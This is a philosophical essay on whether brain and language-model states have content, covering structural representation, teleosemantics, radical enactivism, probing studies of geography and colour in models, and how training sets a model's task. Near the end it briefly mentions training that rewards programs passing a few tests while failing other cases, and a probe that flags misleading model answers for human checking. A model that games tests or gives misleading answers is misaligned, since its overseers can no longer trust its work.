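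Unlike the rat, the tourist already knows what stations are. But Lee and Calder see no reason why only whole agents should have content. They compare this to rotation, since planets and the atoms inside them rotate in the same sense of the word. If someone insists that content requires an agent, Lee and Calder are willing to say that the rat's map has "schmontent" instead. The map is "schmaccurate" when it matches the maze well enough to cause success, other things being equal, and "schminaccurate" when it doesn't. They think science would lose almost nothing by changing the word.

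They may be right about science, since Segundo-Ortin and Hutto already accept that a match between brain and maze can cause success. But schmaccuracy can't be just accuracy under another name if it depends so closely on success. The rabbit in the earlier example runs when it thinks a fox is more likely than not, and foxes cause 20 of every 100 rustles in its meadow. If staying near a fox is ten times as bad as running from the wind, the total harm per 100 rustles is as follows.

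| Prior for a fox in the model | Needless runs | Foxes it stays near | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, which is correct | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.5, which is too high | 24 | 2 | 44 |

The less accurate model is more successful. A rabbit with the correct model could do equally well if it ran whenever the probability of a fox was above one in eleven, so we might sensibly blame the rule for running and not the model. But that means we can tell how accurate the model is without first asking how well the rabbit does with it.

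Lee and Calder handle this case better with another idea, the distinction between a representation's target and its content. If a rat learned its way round one maze and is now in another, the new maze is the target, but the content of the rat's map still concerns the old one, because the map developed in response to it. The map is accurate to the extent that the two mazes agree. By this standard, if the exaggerating rabbit learned its model in a meadow with more foxes, the model is inaccurate here even though it serves the rabbit well. But Lee and Calder also describe content as whatever would have to be true for the animal to succeed, and the two descriptions give different results for this rabbit. The first gives the better result because it appeals to the rabbit's past, which moves the account towards teleosemantics. Lee and Calder accept combining structural representation with teleosemantics.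 In one version, the conditions on structural representation determine which mechanisms represent, and selected functions determine what they represent.

### Adding selected function

Pain and Mann combine the two theories differently. They hold that a model in the brain gets its content by resembling the world, while the signals that pass between levels get theirs from the functions that selection or learning has given them. They treat the levels of a generative model as senders and receivers, as Millikan treated dancing honey bees. A higher level sends predictions to the level below, which sends error signals back up.

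Pain and Mann use an analogy to explain how a higher level, though further from the senses, can give a lower one information about the world. The higher level is like an analyst who never leaves the house and has many forgetful servants. Each servant brings in a letter, and in time the analyst knows more than any one of them.

Their main example is a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. A prediction of what pressing the lever would be like causes the rat to press it. On their view, this prediction both describes the lever and directs the rat to press it. An error signal represents the prediction as wrong by a certain amount, so it is a representation of a representation.

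Pain and Mann don't offer this as a solution to the hard problem. In a note they say that they are writing for those who want a representational reading of predictive processing, and set aside philosophers such as Hutto who read it without representations. They think that philosophers should describe the kinds of content that successful scientists rely on. In one experiment they discuss, monkeys could either judge which way a set of dots was moving or choose a safe reward, worth about 80 per cent of what a correct answer earned. The monkeys chose the safe reward more often when the judgement was harder. Pain and Mann think that a predictive processing explanation of this needs internal states that represent the value of a reward, and that teleosemantics suits this purpose. Hutto and Myin would say that the monkeys need only be sensitive to reward, as the frog is to flies.

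If someone did use the combination to answer the hard problem, it would weaken Segundo-Ortin and Hutto's example of the keys. Pain and Mann allow functions to come from design as well as natural selection. Suppose an engineer gives the device a sensor that detects when a key has stuck and sends a pulse to the part that picks the next key. On their theory, the sensor is a sender, that part is a receiver, and the pulse has the content that the key doesn't fit. So a teleosemanticist can say that the device represents mismatches. The example works against someone who infers content from mismatch alone, but it can't show that designed or selected signals lack content.

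Difficulties appear when we ask what function a level of the model has. Pain and Mann's minimal answer is that it reduces prediction error. They add that this increases the mutual information between the model and the world, and so amounts to representing the world accurately. But high mutual information doesn't guarantee accuracy. The estimates of the rabbit with crossed responses carried as much information about foxes as those of the rabbit that updated correctly, but it relaxed when it should have been alarmed. Pain and Mann could reply that a system which keeps reducing its errors won't end up like that, and this is probably true in most cases. But then "reduces prediction error" and "represents the world accurately" both describe what the same ancestors did, and selection can't favour one description over the other. Hutto and Myin raised the same objection about the frog, where the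 competing descriptions were "fly" and "food".

The question of what content a signal has comes up again in Pain and Mann's example of a rat pressing a lever. They treat the rat's prediction as a misrepresentation because its content is that the rat is pressing the lever, which it isn't doing yet. The rat then acts to remove the error. They also mention a reading on which the prediction is that the rat will soon press the lever, which is true because the rat goes on to press it. They leave open whether to switch to this reading if the first causes trouble. The signal and its effects are the same on both readings, but the signal is false on the first and true on the second.

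Shea raises a similar question about place cells. Suppose a cell fires when a rat is at a particular location, and the rat has learned to set off from there in a certain direction because doing so once led it to food. The cell's firing also correlates with a little black dot on the floor and with a certain arrangement of visible features. Its content could be the location, the dot or the arrangement.

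Here the rat's success helps us choose. If someone rubs out the dot, the route from that location still leads to food. If someone puts the rat by a black dot in another room, the same route leads nowhere, even if that room replicates the visible features of the first. So the rat's success depends on the location, not the dot. We can't easily separate "at this location" from "where going this way leads to food", because both would explain the rat's success, but they differ much less than a fly and a piece of black paper do. The location is the more natural choice because the cell also has a place in a larger structure that matches the maze. Resemblance and function together leave fewer candidates than either does alone.

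Adding function therefore brings back the frog problem, though the question of which content the map has is now less difficult. It also brings back the dispute over whether malfunction is misrepresentation. Natural selection and learning may have given the rat's map the function of matching the maze, but on Segundo-Ortin and Hutto's view, a map that doesn't match the maze is only malfunctioning.

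The representationalist has a better reply here than in the frog's case. Hutto and Myin said that the frog has no standard beyond what fed its ancestors. A predictive animal corrects its model whenever the model predicts badly, even when the mistake does it no harm. If a rat changed its map after finding a wall across a corridor that never led to food, it would be fitting the map to the maze rather than to its success in finding food. That is closer to a standard of accuracy than anything in the frog. But the rat changes its map only because the wall produces signals it didn't predict, so an opponent can say that the standard is only a match between its predictions and its sensory signals. For the map to be wrong about the maze, and not only about what the rat will sense next, its content has to concern more than those signals. Facchin's three conditions were meant to test whether it does.

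## Do structures inside AI models that match the world give them content about it?

A rat can correct its map when it runs into a wall, but a language model trained only on text never encounters physical objects, because it only takes in and produces words. If some of its internal states are nonetheless about walls or cities, that can't be because the model has perceived them.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text could learn the form of a language but not its meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the connection and starts answering one of the speakers itself. Its answers may seem sensible, but it has no way of connecting the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.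 Its states may covary with coconuts indirectly, through the word, but this link is weak because people also use the word when no coconut is near or when they are making up a story.

Resemblance might be another way for a model's states to get content. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies the theory of structural representation, which Gładziejewski, Shea and others developed for brains, to text-only language models. He assumes for the sake of argument that a resemblance can give a system's states content if the system exploits it. Radical enactivists reject this assumption, but experiments can still show whether a language model's states have such a resemblance and whether the model exploits it.

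### Colours and places in activation space

Each layer of a language model turns its input into a list of numbers, one for each unit in the layer. Researchers treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension per unit.

Words with similar meanings tend to produce nearby points. "Country", "town" and "city" might form one cluster, and "income", "payment" and "costs" another. Directions matter as well as distances. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues took the point for "king" in an early language model, subtracted "man", added "woman", and arrived close to "queen".

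Researchers often call a direction in such a space a "feature", but they also use that word for whatever the direction corresponds to, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object that this confuses vehicle and content. Finding out which directions a model uses does not settle what, if anything, they are about.

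Two early studies found activation spaces that resemble something outside the model. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared colour words in three language models with CIELAB, a space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They took the 18 most common names from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They then checked whether words that are close together in the model stand for colours that look alike, for instance whether "red" is closer to "orange" than to "green", as it is in CIELAB.

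They measured the match with Kendall's τ, the share of such comparisons on which the two spaces agree minus the share on which they disagree. In the best layer of a model called BERT, τ reached 0.26, which means the spaces agreed on about 63 per cent of the comparisons, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The match is modest, but no significant match remained when the researchers shuffled the positions of the colours.

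Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found a much closer match for geography. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through existing models, including Meta's Llama-2 family, and recorded the activations. For each layer they fitted a linear probe, which predicts a place's latitude and longitude from weighted sums of the layer's activations. (Williams describes them as training the language models on this data, but they trained only the probes.) They then tested the probes on places not used in the fitting. With the largest Llama-2 model, the predictions accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, 86 per cent for places in the United States, and 36 per cent for places in New York City. Probes also predicted the years in which historical figures died, accounting for 84 per cent of the variation.

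### Words that mirror the world

Structural resemblances are easy to find, so a match alone doesn't show that a system represents anything. The matches in AI models are too systematic to be coincidences, but Williams points out that they more likely come from patterns in text. People write about neighbouring places in similar words, so the patterns among place names in a large body of text will resemble a map. A model that only tracked those patterns would have an internal structure that resembled the map too. The model would benefit from the resemblance between its states and the words, and the resemblance to the world would be a side effect.

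The colour study already contained evidence for this. Abdou and colleagues ran the same comparison on simpler methods that rely only on which words appear near each other. Counting neighbours within three words gave a τ of 0.17. fastText, which learns one fixed point for each word from the words around it, gave 0.23, not far below BERT's 0.26. They also found that colour words which often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched the colour space less well, as we should expect if the match comes from the way people write about colours.

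*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proposes that such shapes come from simple correlations between words, which it shows are enough to arrange the months in a circle, historical dates along a curve and places on a curved sheet. The proofs concern simple word-embedding models, which, like fastText, learn a fixed point for each word, but the predictions also hold for a range of larger models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) similarly explains how models arrange categories and their members. Words close together in WordNet, a database that sorts words by meaning, appear together more often than chance predicts, and this excess falls towards zero as the distance grows.

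Some of the evidence for maps inside language models might come from word relations alone. Bastien Liétard and colleagues found in 2021 that BERT and two other language models were no better at predicting the coordinates of cities than Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed point. Gurnee and Tegmark thought that study used too few cities and too small a model, but they didn't try fixed word points on their own data. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) makes this comparison for several published studies by repeating their analyses with fixed points in place of the models' activations. Where the language models do better, it separates skill at sorting places into the right countries, which richer word relations ought to improve, from skill at putting places in the right order within a country, which a map would also require.

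The distinction matters because a probe can make the first skill look like a map. Suppose a model has one direction in its activation space for being in France and another for being in Japan, but none for north and south. If someone fits a probe to predict latitude, the probe can assign 46 degrees to the French direction and 36 to the Japanese one, and its predictions will be nearly right for most places in both countries. But the information about latitude is in the probe, which learned it from the coordinates the experimenter supplied.

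Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this problem by fitting probes with all the places in one country left out, then using them on that country. A probe that had only learned a list of countries couldn't place a missing one. The researchers scored each prediction by the proportion of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the average score rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when they left the country out. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has the geography, because the model might have directions in its activations for larger regions, such as "in Europe", that would help the probe place a missing country.

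Simple counts of neighbouring words don't explain everything that language models learn. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with models trained on speech addressed to children. Each word under study had two tokens, or units of input, one for the surroundings and one for speech. Early in training, a model's success at predicting the speech token from the surroundings token followed how often the two had occurred together, but its later improvements did not. This is evidence against the view that models memorise which tokens go together. But the models could still be using only a more complicated relation between tokens.

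### Adding one vector

Williams turns Shea's two requirements, which Facchin applied to Bovet's robot, into two tests for which resemblance a model exploits, if any. The first, causal sensitivity, is met if the model's processing depends on the internal relations that are supposed to represent something. The second, success relevance, is met if the model does better at its tasks when those relations match the target more closely.

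For causal sensitivity, Williams cites Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They gave GPT2-Medium, a small model with 24 layers, an example question and answer about a capital city, then asked it for the capital of Poland and decoded its provisional answer after each layer. The answer was "Poland" for several layers, then changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19 because one part of that layer had added a particular vector (a list of numbers that can be pictured as a step in activation space).

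They copied this vector and used it on inputs unrelated to capitals. One input repeated the words "table mug free China", which would normally lead the model to produce "China" again. When they replaced the output of the corresponding parts of the last few layers with the copied vector, the model produced "Beijing".

This worked less reliably across all 248 countries and territories. On average, the correct capital rose from about tenth to about third among the model's candidates for the next word, and it came first in 21 per cent of cases. The vector had no real effect in about 37 per cent of cases. The researchers suspect that the model only weakly associated some lesser-known countries with their capitals. The effect on capitals was also weaker in GPT-J, a larger model.

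Williams treats this as a hint about how a model could pass the test. He speculates that the model works out the step from "France" to "Paris" in activation space and then takes the same step from "Poland". If that is right, the relation between two points affects the model's processing. Merullo and colleagues showed that adding this vector turns many countries into their capitals, but not that the model gets the vector by comparing "France" with "Paris".

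Even if it does, we can't tell from the result whether the step corresponds to the relation between a country and its capital or to a relation between two words. Merullo and colleagues compare their vector to the arithmetic with "king" and "queen", which also works in older models that assign each word a fixed point. They found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, and the older models have the same limitation.

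### Moving a city's coordinates

For success relevance, we would have to show that a language model does better because its internal states resemble a map.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to do this with GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They fitted a probe that predicted a city's coordinates from the model's activations. Then they changed each city's activations in small steps to move the probe's prediction towards or away from the true coordinates, and had the model continue a sentence saying that the city "is located in the country of".

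| Change to the activations | Effect on how often the model named the right country |
| --- | --- |
| Towards the true coordinates | up by 0.2 percentage points |
| Away from the true coordinates | down by 50 percentage points, to almost zero |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses its spatial representation to predict the next word. They suggest the improvement was tiny because the model was already close to its best. But if a fall of 50 points took its accuracy almost to zero, it must have started at about 50 per cent, naming the wrong country for around half the cities. If the model worked out the country from the coordinates, correcting them should have fixed some of these errors.

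The results make more sense if the model uses something correlated with the coordinates, such as a direction for being in France. A large push away from the true coordinates would disrupt that feature too, while a small correction to the coordinates would add nothing to it. The push may also have damaged the activations in ways unrelated to geography. Chen and colleagues checked for this in a separate test, where they trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. They found that random changes made no difference, but they report no such check for the sentence test.

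Moving the activations for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, though not by enough to change its answer. Random damage to the activations wouldn't do that, but a model that only had directions for countries and continents might respond the same way.

Williams also objects that Chen and colleagues assumed a model like GPT-Neo has the task of getting the facts right. They counted an answer as a success if it named the right country, although GPT-Neo had only learned to predict the next word.

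### Warsaw and Kraków

Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly, so for a while most people go on writing that the capital of Poland is Warsaw. The model, which nobody has retrained, does the same. "Warsaw" is now a failure if the model's task is to answer questions about capitals, but still a success if its task is to predict the next word that people write.

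An invented example shows how much the two tasks differ. In the week after the move, 95 of every 100 new sentences that begin "The capital of Poland is" continue with "Warsaw" and five with "Kraków". In next-word training, the penalty for each word is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so we can compare two models by their penalties.

| | Probability of "Warsaw" | Probability of "Kraków" | Average penalty | Is its favourite answer true? |
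| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | no |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.85 | yes |

Model B's penalty is about fourteen times Model A's, so further training on the new sentences would push Model B away from the truth.

We can't say which resemblances a model exploits, and so what it could represent, until we know what counts as success. If we describe the model as answering questions, the relation between real countries and their capitals is relevant, but if we describe it as predicting words, a match with the patterns in the text is enough.

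### What training strengthens

Williams chooses between the two descriptions by looking at how the model came to behave as it does. He follows Shea, who holds that an outcome counts as success for an organism if it helped to stabilise the organism's behaviour in the past. Shea describes three ways this happens. Natural selection spreads behaviour that helps animals leave offspring, behaviour such as finding food keeps an animal alive to repeat it, and animals learn to repeat what has brought them good results.

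A language model's history is its training, which begins with next-word prediction, or pre-training. The model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's connections to make the token that actually came next more probable. The true answer is often the most probable one, but pre-training does not penalize a probable continuation for being false. Williams therefore concludes that the task of a model with only this training is to predict tokens.

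Many models get further training from human feedback. People choose the better of two responses from the model, and the developers train a second network to predict these choices. The second network's scores then guide changes to the language model. Developers may ask the raters to judge how honest and helpful a response is, so a false answer tends to lose *because* it is false. Williams thinks this can give a model the task of producing true answers. Such a model would be failing if it answered "Warsaw" after the move to Kraków. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), though they think that next-word training alone may also select for states with content about the world in limited domains.

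The two kinds of training are more alike than this suggests. Next-word training, too, strengthened the answer "Warsaw" partly because Warsaw is the capital, since that is why people wrote "Warsaw" in their sentences. And a rater who hadn't heard about Kraków would prefer "Warsaw", so feedback would also strengthen a false answer. In both cases, the facts affect the model through somebody's beliefs.

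Next-word training still differs from rater feedback, because it strengthens whatever people write, including things they don't believe. If a boy in a story fails a geography test by writing down the wrong capital, next-word training makes that wrong capital more probable at that point in the story. A rater who wants an honest answer to a question will penalize the same mistake, so feedback strengthens what raters take to be true.

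This raises the problem of the frog and the fly again. A model trained on feedback might have the task of giving true answers or the task of giving answers that raters believe, and the two tasks differ only when the raters are wrong. Williams appeals to Shea's account of the frog, on which its task is to catch flies or food because that is what stabilised its snapping, while the fact that its prey is small and black explains nothing. But the raters' beliefs do help explain what stabilised the model's answers, and they are a more direct cause than the facts. Truth may still be the better description of the task, because raters look things up and change their minds when they turn out to be wrong. In that case, the model's standard of truth comes from the raters' practice of correcting themselves, much as Hutto and Myin think a speaker's does.

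### The experiment Williams proposes

A model's task doesn't determine which resemblance the model exploits. A model whose only task is to predict words might use real geography to do so. Williams imagines one continuing a text by somebody who knows little geography. It might start from the actual capital and then adjust its answer to produce the kind of mistake this writer would make. But a model trained with feedback might get its true answers from patterns among words.

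He proposes to separate these possibilities by changing the activation space in two ways. This requires countries whose capital is not the city most often mentioned with them. Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example, but people probably mention Sydney more often when they write about Australia, and Nigeria and Lagos may be a similar case. An experimenter could adjust the points in one layer so that the relations among them more closely match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs of words that most often occur together. If the model exploits the real relation, there should be a layer in which the first adjustment helps it more than the second, and weakening the match with real capitals should do more harm than weakening the match with the words.

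She would have to measure help and harm by how well the model does its own task. For a model trained only to predict the next word, the measure is the probability it gives to the words that actually come next. For a model trained on feedback, it is the truth of its answers. Chen and colleagues' experiment falls short in two ways, because they varied only the match with real coordinates and they measured truth in a model whose task was prediction.

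A difficulty with this proposal is that the statistics of words include many patterns. "Sydney" may be the city that appears most often near "Australia", but after "The capital of Australia is", the usual continuation is surely "Canberra". If the experimenter uses only the simple pattern while the model relies on the longer one, adjusting the points towards "Sydney" would worsen the model's predictions, and it would look as if the model relied on real capitals. But if she counts every pattern in the text, matching the statistics perfectly is the same as predicting words perfectly, so no match with real capitals could help the model more. The experiment can therefore rule out particular statistical explanations one at a time, but not all of them at once.

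It also matters which questions the experimenter asks. Chen and colleagues asked which country a city was in, and a model could answer that with a list of cities for each country and no map. A question about the order of places within a country would be a better test, for the reason given in *World Properties without World Models*. The experimenter could ask whether Lyon is north of Marseille, then gradually shift the activations for Lyon southwards and see whether the answer changes at about the point where Lyon would pass Marseille. The paper only compares models with fixed word points and doesn't alter anything inside a model, so it can't show what a model uses, but it does help to show where to intervene.

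Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activity varied with the release dates of songs, films and books. In an appendix to their study, they tested whether changing the unit's activity would change the model's answers. They gave the model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. When they fixed the unit's activity at different levels, the model's prediction changed for each of the three works they tried. This is good evidence that the unit affects the model's answers. They didn't test whether a closer match with the real dates makes the model more successful, or compare that match with a match to the words people use about each decade.

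### Images and tools

Williams limits his argument to models that have no contact with the world except through text, which he calls "basic" language models in the journal version of the paper. He mentions exceptions that already existed in 2022, including SayCan, in which a language model helped a robot fetch a sponge and wipe up a spilt drink, and a model that could take actions in a web browser.

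Such abilities are no longer unusual. The leading models of 2026 take images as well as text, and developers train them to use tools, for example to search the web or run programs. So their inputs, outputs and training are no longer limited to text. The results that tools return can also provide success conditions in training, in addition to next-word prediction and human ratings.

Training on images probably makes less difference here than one might expect. A photograph gives a model a link to a scene that doesn't depend on anybody's words, but a model trained to predict the captions of photographs is still predicting what people write. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding images, or a body, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. In preliminary tests, Abdou and colleagues also found that two models trained on text together with pictures or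 video matched the colour space about as well as the text-only models did. Those tests date from 2021 and used much smaller models than today's, so they are only weak evidence about current ones.

Training with tools makes more difference to Williams's argument. Suppose developers train a model to write programs by reinforcing whatever it did when a program runs correctly. Whether a program runs correctly doesn't depend on what people have written about such programs or what a rater believes about this one. A model could perfectly predict what programmers would write and still fail if programmers usually get that kind of problem wrong. On Shea's account, the model's success conditions then concern how the program behaves in the world outside the text. A resemblance between the model's states and the behaviour of programs could therefore pass the test of success relevance.

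This works only as well as the developers' check. If they run only a few tests on each program, training will also reward programs that pass those tests but fail in other cases. The task might then be to write working programs or to pass the tests, and we would again have to choose between two descriptions of the same history. This approach also covers only what the tools deal with. Learning to write working programs doesn't obviously give a model any task that concerns the position of Lyon.

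A current model has usually been through all of these kinds of training in turn, and Williams doesn't address whether later training can give a structure a new function. Suppose next-word training produced an arrangement of cities in some layer, and later training left it almost unchanged. The arrangement might still have only the function of predicting words, since that is how it arose. But on Shea's account, what counts as success also depends on what keeps a disposition in place. Feathers may have kept animals warm before they helped birds to fly, and they now have both functions. Similarly, an arrangement that arose from next-word training could acquire the function of matching real places if later training kept it because it led to true answers or successful actions. To show this, researchers would need to compare versions of the model from different stages of training and find out whether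 later training would have changed the arrangement if it had matched the real places less well.

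## If radical enactivism is right, what can still be said about the states of AI models?

Hutto and Myin do not seem to have written about language models. Other enactivists have, but they mostly ask whether a model is an agent or a speaker. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), for instance, takes a position between inflationary and deflationary accounts of systems like ChatGPT and concentrates on whether they are agents. So to find out what radical enactivism implies about a model's internal states, we have to extend its defenders' arguments about frogs, brains and people.

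### What does a low loss show?

Next-word training reduces a model's loss, the average penalty for its predictions. The usual loss is called cross-entropy. If p(w) is how often the word w comes next in the text, and q(w) is the probability the model gives it, the formula is:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next word is even for someone who knows all the frequencies. The other term is the KL divergence from the text to the model.

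Suppose people who write "The bridge is" continue with "open" 80 per cent of the time and "closed" 20 per cent of the time, while a model gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or 0.500 nats. The cross-entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4), or 0.592 nats. The difference of 0.092 is the divergence, the only part of the cross-entropy that training can remove. Nobody knows the exact entropy of real text, so developers can't say how much of a model's loss they could still eliminate. But the entropy doesn't change when the model does, so any fall in the loss is an equal fall in the divergence. Surprise was the corresponding fixed term in the rabbit's free energy.

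Kirchhoff and Robertson argued that the KL divergence amounts to covariance and therefore gives us no reason to believe in content. If they are right, a low loss is no evidence of content. Their claim that divergence is covariance looks mistaken, but the conclusion about loss doesn't depend on it. If we counted red as "open" and white as "closed", a bag of eighty red marbles and twenty white ones would have a loss of 0.500 on this sentence. No model could do better, even though the bag isn't about a bridge.

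The loss can score a single guess, because the training algorithm has the actual next word. This is an advantage over the measures that Kiefer and Hohwy proposed for brains, which couldn't show that a rabbit was wrong about a particular fox. If the next word is "closed", the penalty is −ln 0.4, or 0.916. But the loss compares the model's prediction with a word, not with a bridge, so the penalty would be the same if the sentence came from a novel and the bridge had never existed.

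Very good predictions can still be evidence of structure inside a model. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, so a model that completes sums it has never seen probably has some internal process for addition rather than a list of answers. Similarly, good predictions about towns that rarely appear in the training text might be a reason to look for a map inside the model. A radical enactivist can accept this, because the predictions are then evidence only of structure. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto disagree with Lee and Calder about whether a structure that a system exploits has content.

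Korbak (2019) argues against Hutto and Myin that a system can acquire contentful representations through unsupervised learning, in which nobody labels the data with the right answers, and he cites neural language models in support. He also uses Brian Skyrms's work on signalling games. In a simple example, a lookout sees either a fox or a hawk and raises a red or a blue flag. A partner who sees only the flag either runs or hides, and both gain if the response suits the predator. They start at random and repeat whatever worked, and in time they usually settle on a different colour for each predator without ever having agreed on a code.

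Hutto and Myin would treat the flags as they treat the bee's dance, as signals that have a function but are not true or false. Korbak's other objection, that their own account of how content emerged assumes the same kind of bootstrapping, is harder to answer. If creatures without contentful states could come to make claims, Hutto and Myin need to explain why a network can't. Their best reply is probably that villagers correct each other by looking at the bridge, while next-word training corrects a model by looking at text. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out claims by a model that developers train by running its programs and reinforcing whatever made them work.

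### Where would the content come from?

Radical enactivists hold that content depends on certain social practices, and people constantly use sentences produced by language models in those practices. There are at least three views about what the models gain from this.

According to Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, a model can put "The bridge is open" on a screen, but only people can treat the sentence as correct or incorrect, ask for evidence, and answer for the consequences if someone drives there. Fenoglio calls this asymmetric communication and says that it doesn't depend on how capable the model is. On this view, a hallucination, in which a model produces a fluent falsehood, is a sentence that comes with no entitlement to rely on it, rather than a failure of reasoning.

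This seems right about responsibility, but less so about truth. Suppose a bridge is closed, but a model writes "The bridge is open" in a maintenance log that nobody reads. It is odd to say that this entry is neither true nor false, since a false diary entry is false even if nobody opens the diary. Fenoglio could answer that human norms would make the entry incorrect if anyone applied them to it. But then the words already have a meaning, even if nobody reads them.

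Another view is that models inherit content from the language they produce. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, recommends judging their outputs by theories of linguistic rather than mental content. He applies two such theories, Millikan's theory and Gareth Evans's account of names. On Evans's account, some people know what a name refers to, and others pick up the name from them. Someone who has never been near Kraków can refer to it by taking part in this practice. Grindrod argues that a model's words can similarly have meaning because they depend on an existing language, even if the model has no thoughts of its own.

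*Technohybridism* (2026) groups this with other accounts, including Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that a model's words may refer because of its place in the community whose writing it learned from. It also raises the reverse question of how a community's meanings might change once people read and repeat what models write. If a word's meaning depends partly on how people use it, and people increasingly use it as models do, then models also affect the meanings they learned from the community.

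The inheritance view suits radical enactivism well. If a railway departure board shows a late train as on time, what it shows is false, but nobody has to find a false state in its circuits. A model's output could be false in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because the railway company put up the board to make announcements and stands behind them, while nobody may have intended a model to produce a particular sentence. But the sentence isn't an accident either, as words traced in sand by the wind would be.

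Inheritance gives content to the model's words but not to its activations, which no community uses to say anything. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) combines inheritance with a view like Fenoglio's. On its account, people use models within linguistic practices in which the models don't participate, and a model's apparent competence is "an inheritance from the human authors" of its training text. Some of a model's internal states might also inherit content, as in Raleigh's calculator. Someone who studied how a model adds could say that one of its components carries the one, but that content would still come from us.

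The remaining view is that a system could have content of its own if it took part in the practice of making and correcting claims. The philosopher Robert Brandom has the most detailed account of this practice. On Brandom's account, someone who says that a bridge is open commits himself to other claims, such as that cars can cross it. Others can ask what entitles him to say so, and he loses the entitlement if he can't answer. Brandom compares this to a game in which each player keeps score of everyone's commitments and entitlements, including his own.

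Lacking senses may not exclude a language model from this game. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) distinguishes Brandom's theory, which lets perception play a part in inference, from a stricter one that leaves perception out. It suggests that text-only models may fit only the stricter theory, while models that also take images could fit Brandom's. Today's leading models take images, so this obstacle has largely gone, at least if processing an image can serve as perception.

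Correction is more of a problem. Suppose a chatbot says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and withdraws the claim when a user objects. This looks like a move in Brandom's game. But if the chatbot would withdraw "Canberra" just as readily, its standard is what the user accepts. Hutto and Myin's villagers have to correct each other according to how things are. A system that looked up the answer, defended "Canberra" and stopped repeating the mistake to other people would come closer to meeting that standard.

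Fenoglio would say that even this isn't enough, because the criterion is "not behavioral but positional". A participant has to belong to a practice where others can challenge and sanction it, and where it bears the consequences. No test of a model's abilities could show that it has such a position, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give one to an artificial system. Two copies of the same network could therefore differ in whether they make claims, if one institution held its copy to account and another didn't. Similarly, a registrar's signature on a marriage form can make a couple married when the same signature written by someone else would not. A harder question is what could count as a sanction for a system that may have nothing to lose.

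Many enactivists would object earlier, because they tie meaning to the perspective of a living being, which they call sense-making. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that language models have a kind of linguistic competence that enactivists long thought impossible without sense-making, so either the models are sense-makers without living bodies or this competence doesn't require sense-making. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, are closer to the second answer. They hold that much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use, which a model can reproduce without any mental capacities. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, question whether the models are as competent as people claim, because such claims often assume that a language is a complete thing that a model could capture.

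Another paper in the enactivist tradition, *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026), holds that models "do" language without understanding it. It proposes that they carry out practices, a pre-linguistic sort of thinking, instead of forming distributed representations. But researchers have found patterns spread across a model's activations from which they can read where places are and when people died. An enactivist has to accept that these patterns exist, but can still deny that they are representations.

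For Hutto and Myin, whether something is directed at the world depends less on being alive than on having the right history. Training, like the frog's evolution, is a history that keeps what works. So a radical enactivist could perhaps allow that a model is directed at whatever its training rewarded it for dealing with, such as words or working programs. Nothing in the model would be true or false on that account, but the model would have the kind of basis from which, on their theory, people developed the ability to make claims.

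### Reading and changing activations

Williams points out that much research on the internals of language models, such as work with probes, assumes that the models have representations. But the methods work without that assumption. A probe works if an activation correlates with something, and an intervention works if changing the activation changes the output. Radical enactivists accept both correlation and causation.

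Suppose researchers check 1,000 of a model's answers and find that 50 are misleading. A probe flags 40 of those 50, and also 19 of the other 950. An answer picked at random has a 5 per cent chance of being misleading, while a flagged answer has a 68 per cent chance (40 of 59). That could justify holding back flagged answers for a person to check. The flag is evidence of a misleading answer as smoke is evidence of fire. Researchers can use the probe without settling whether it represents misleading answers, just as people can use a smoke alarm without settling whether it represents fires.

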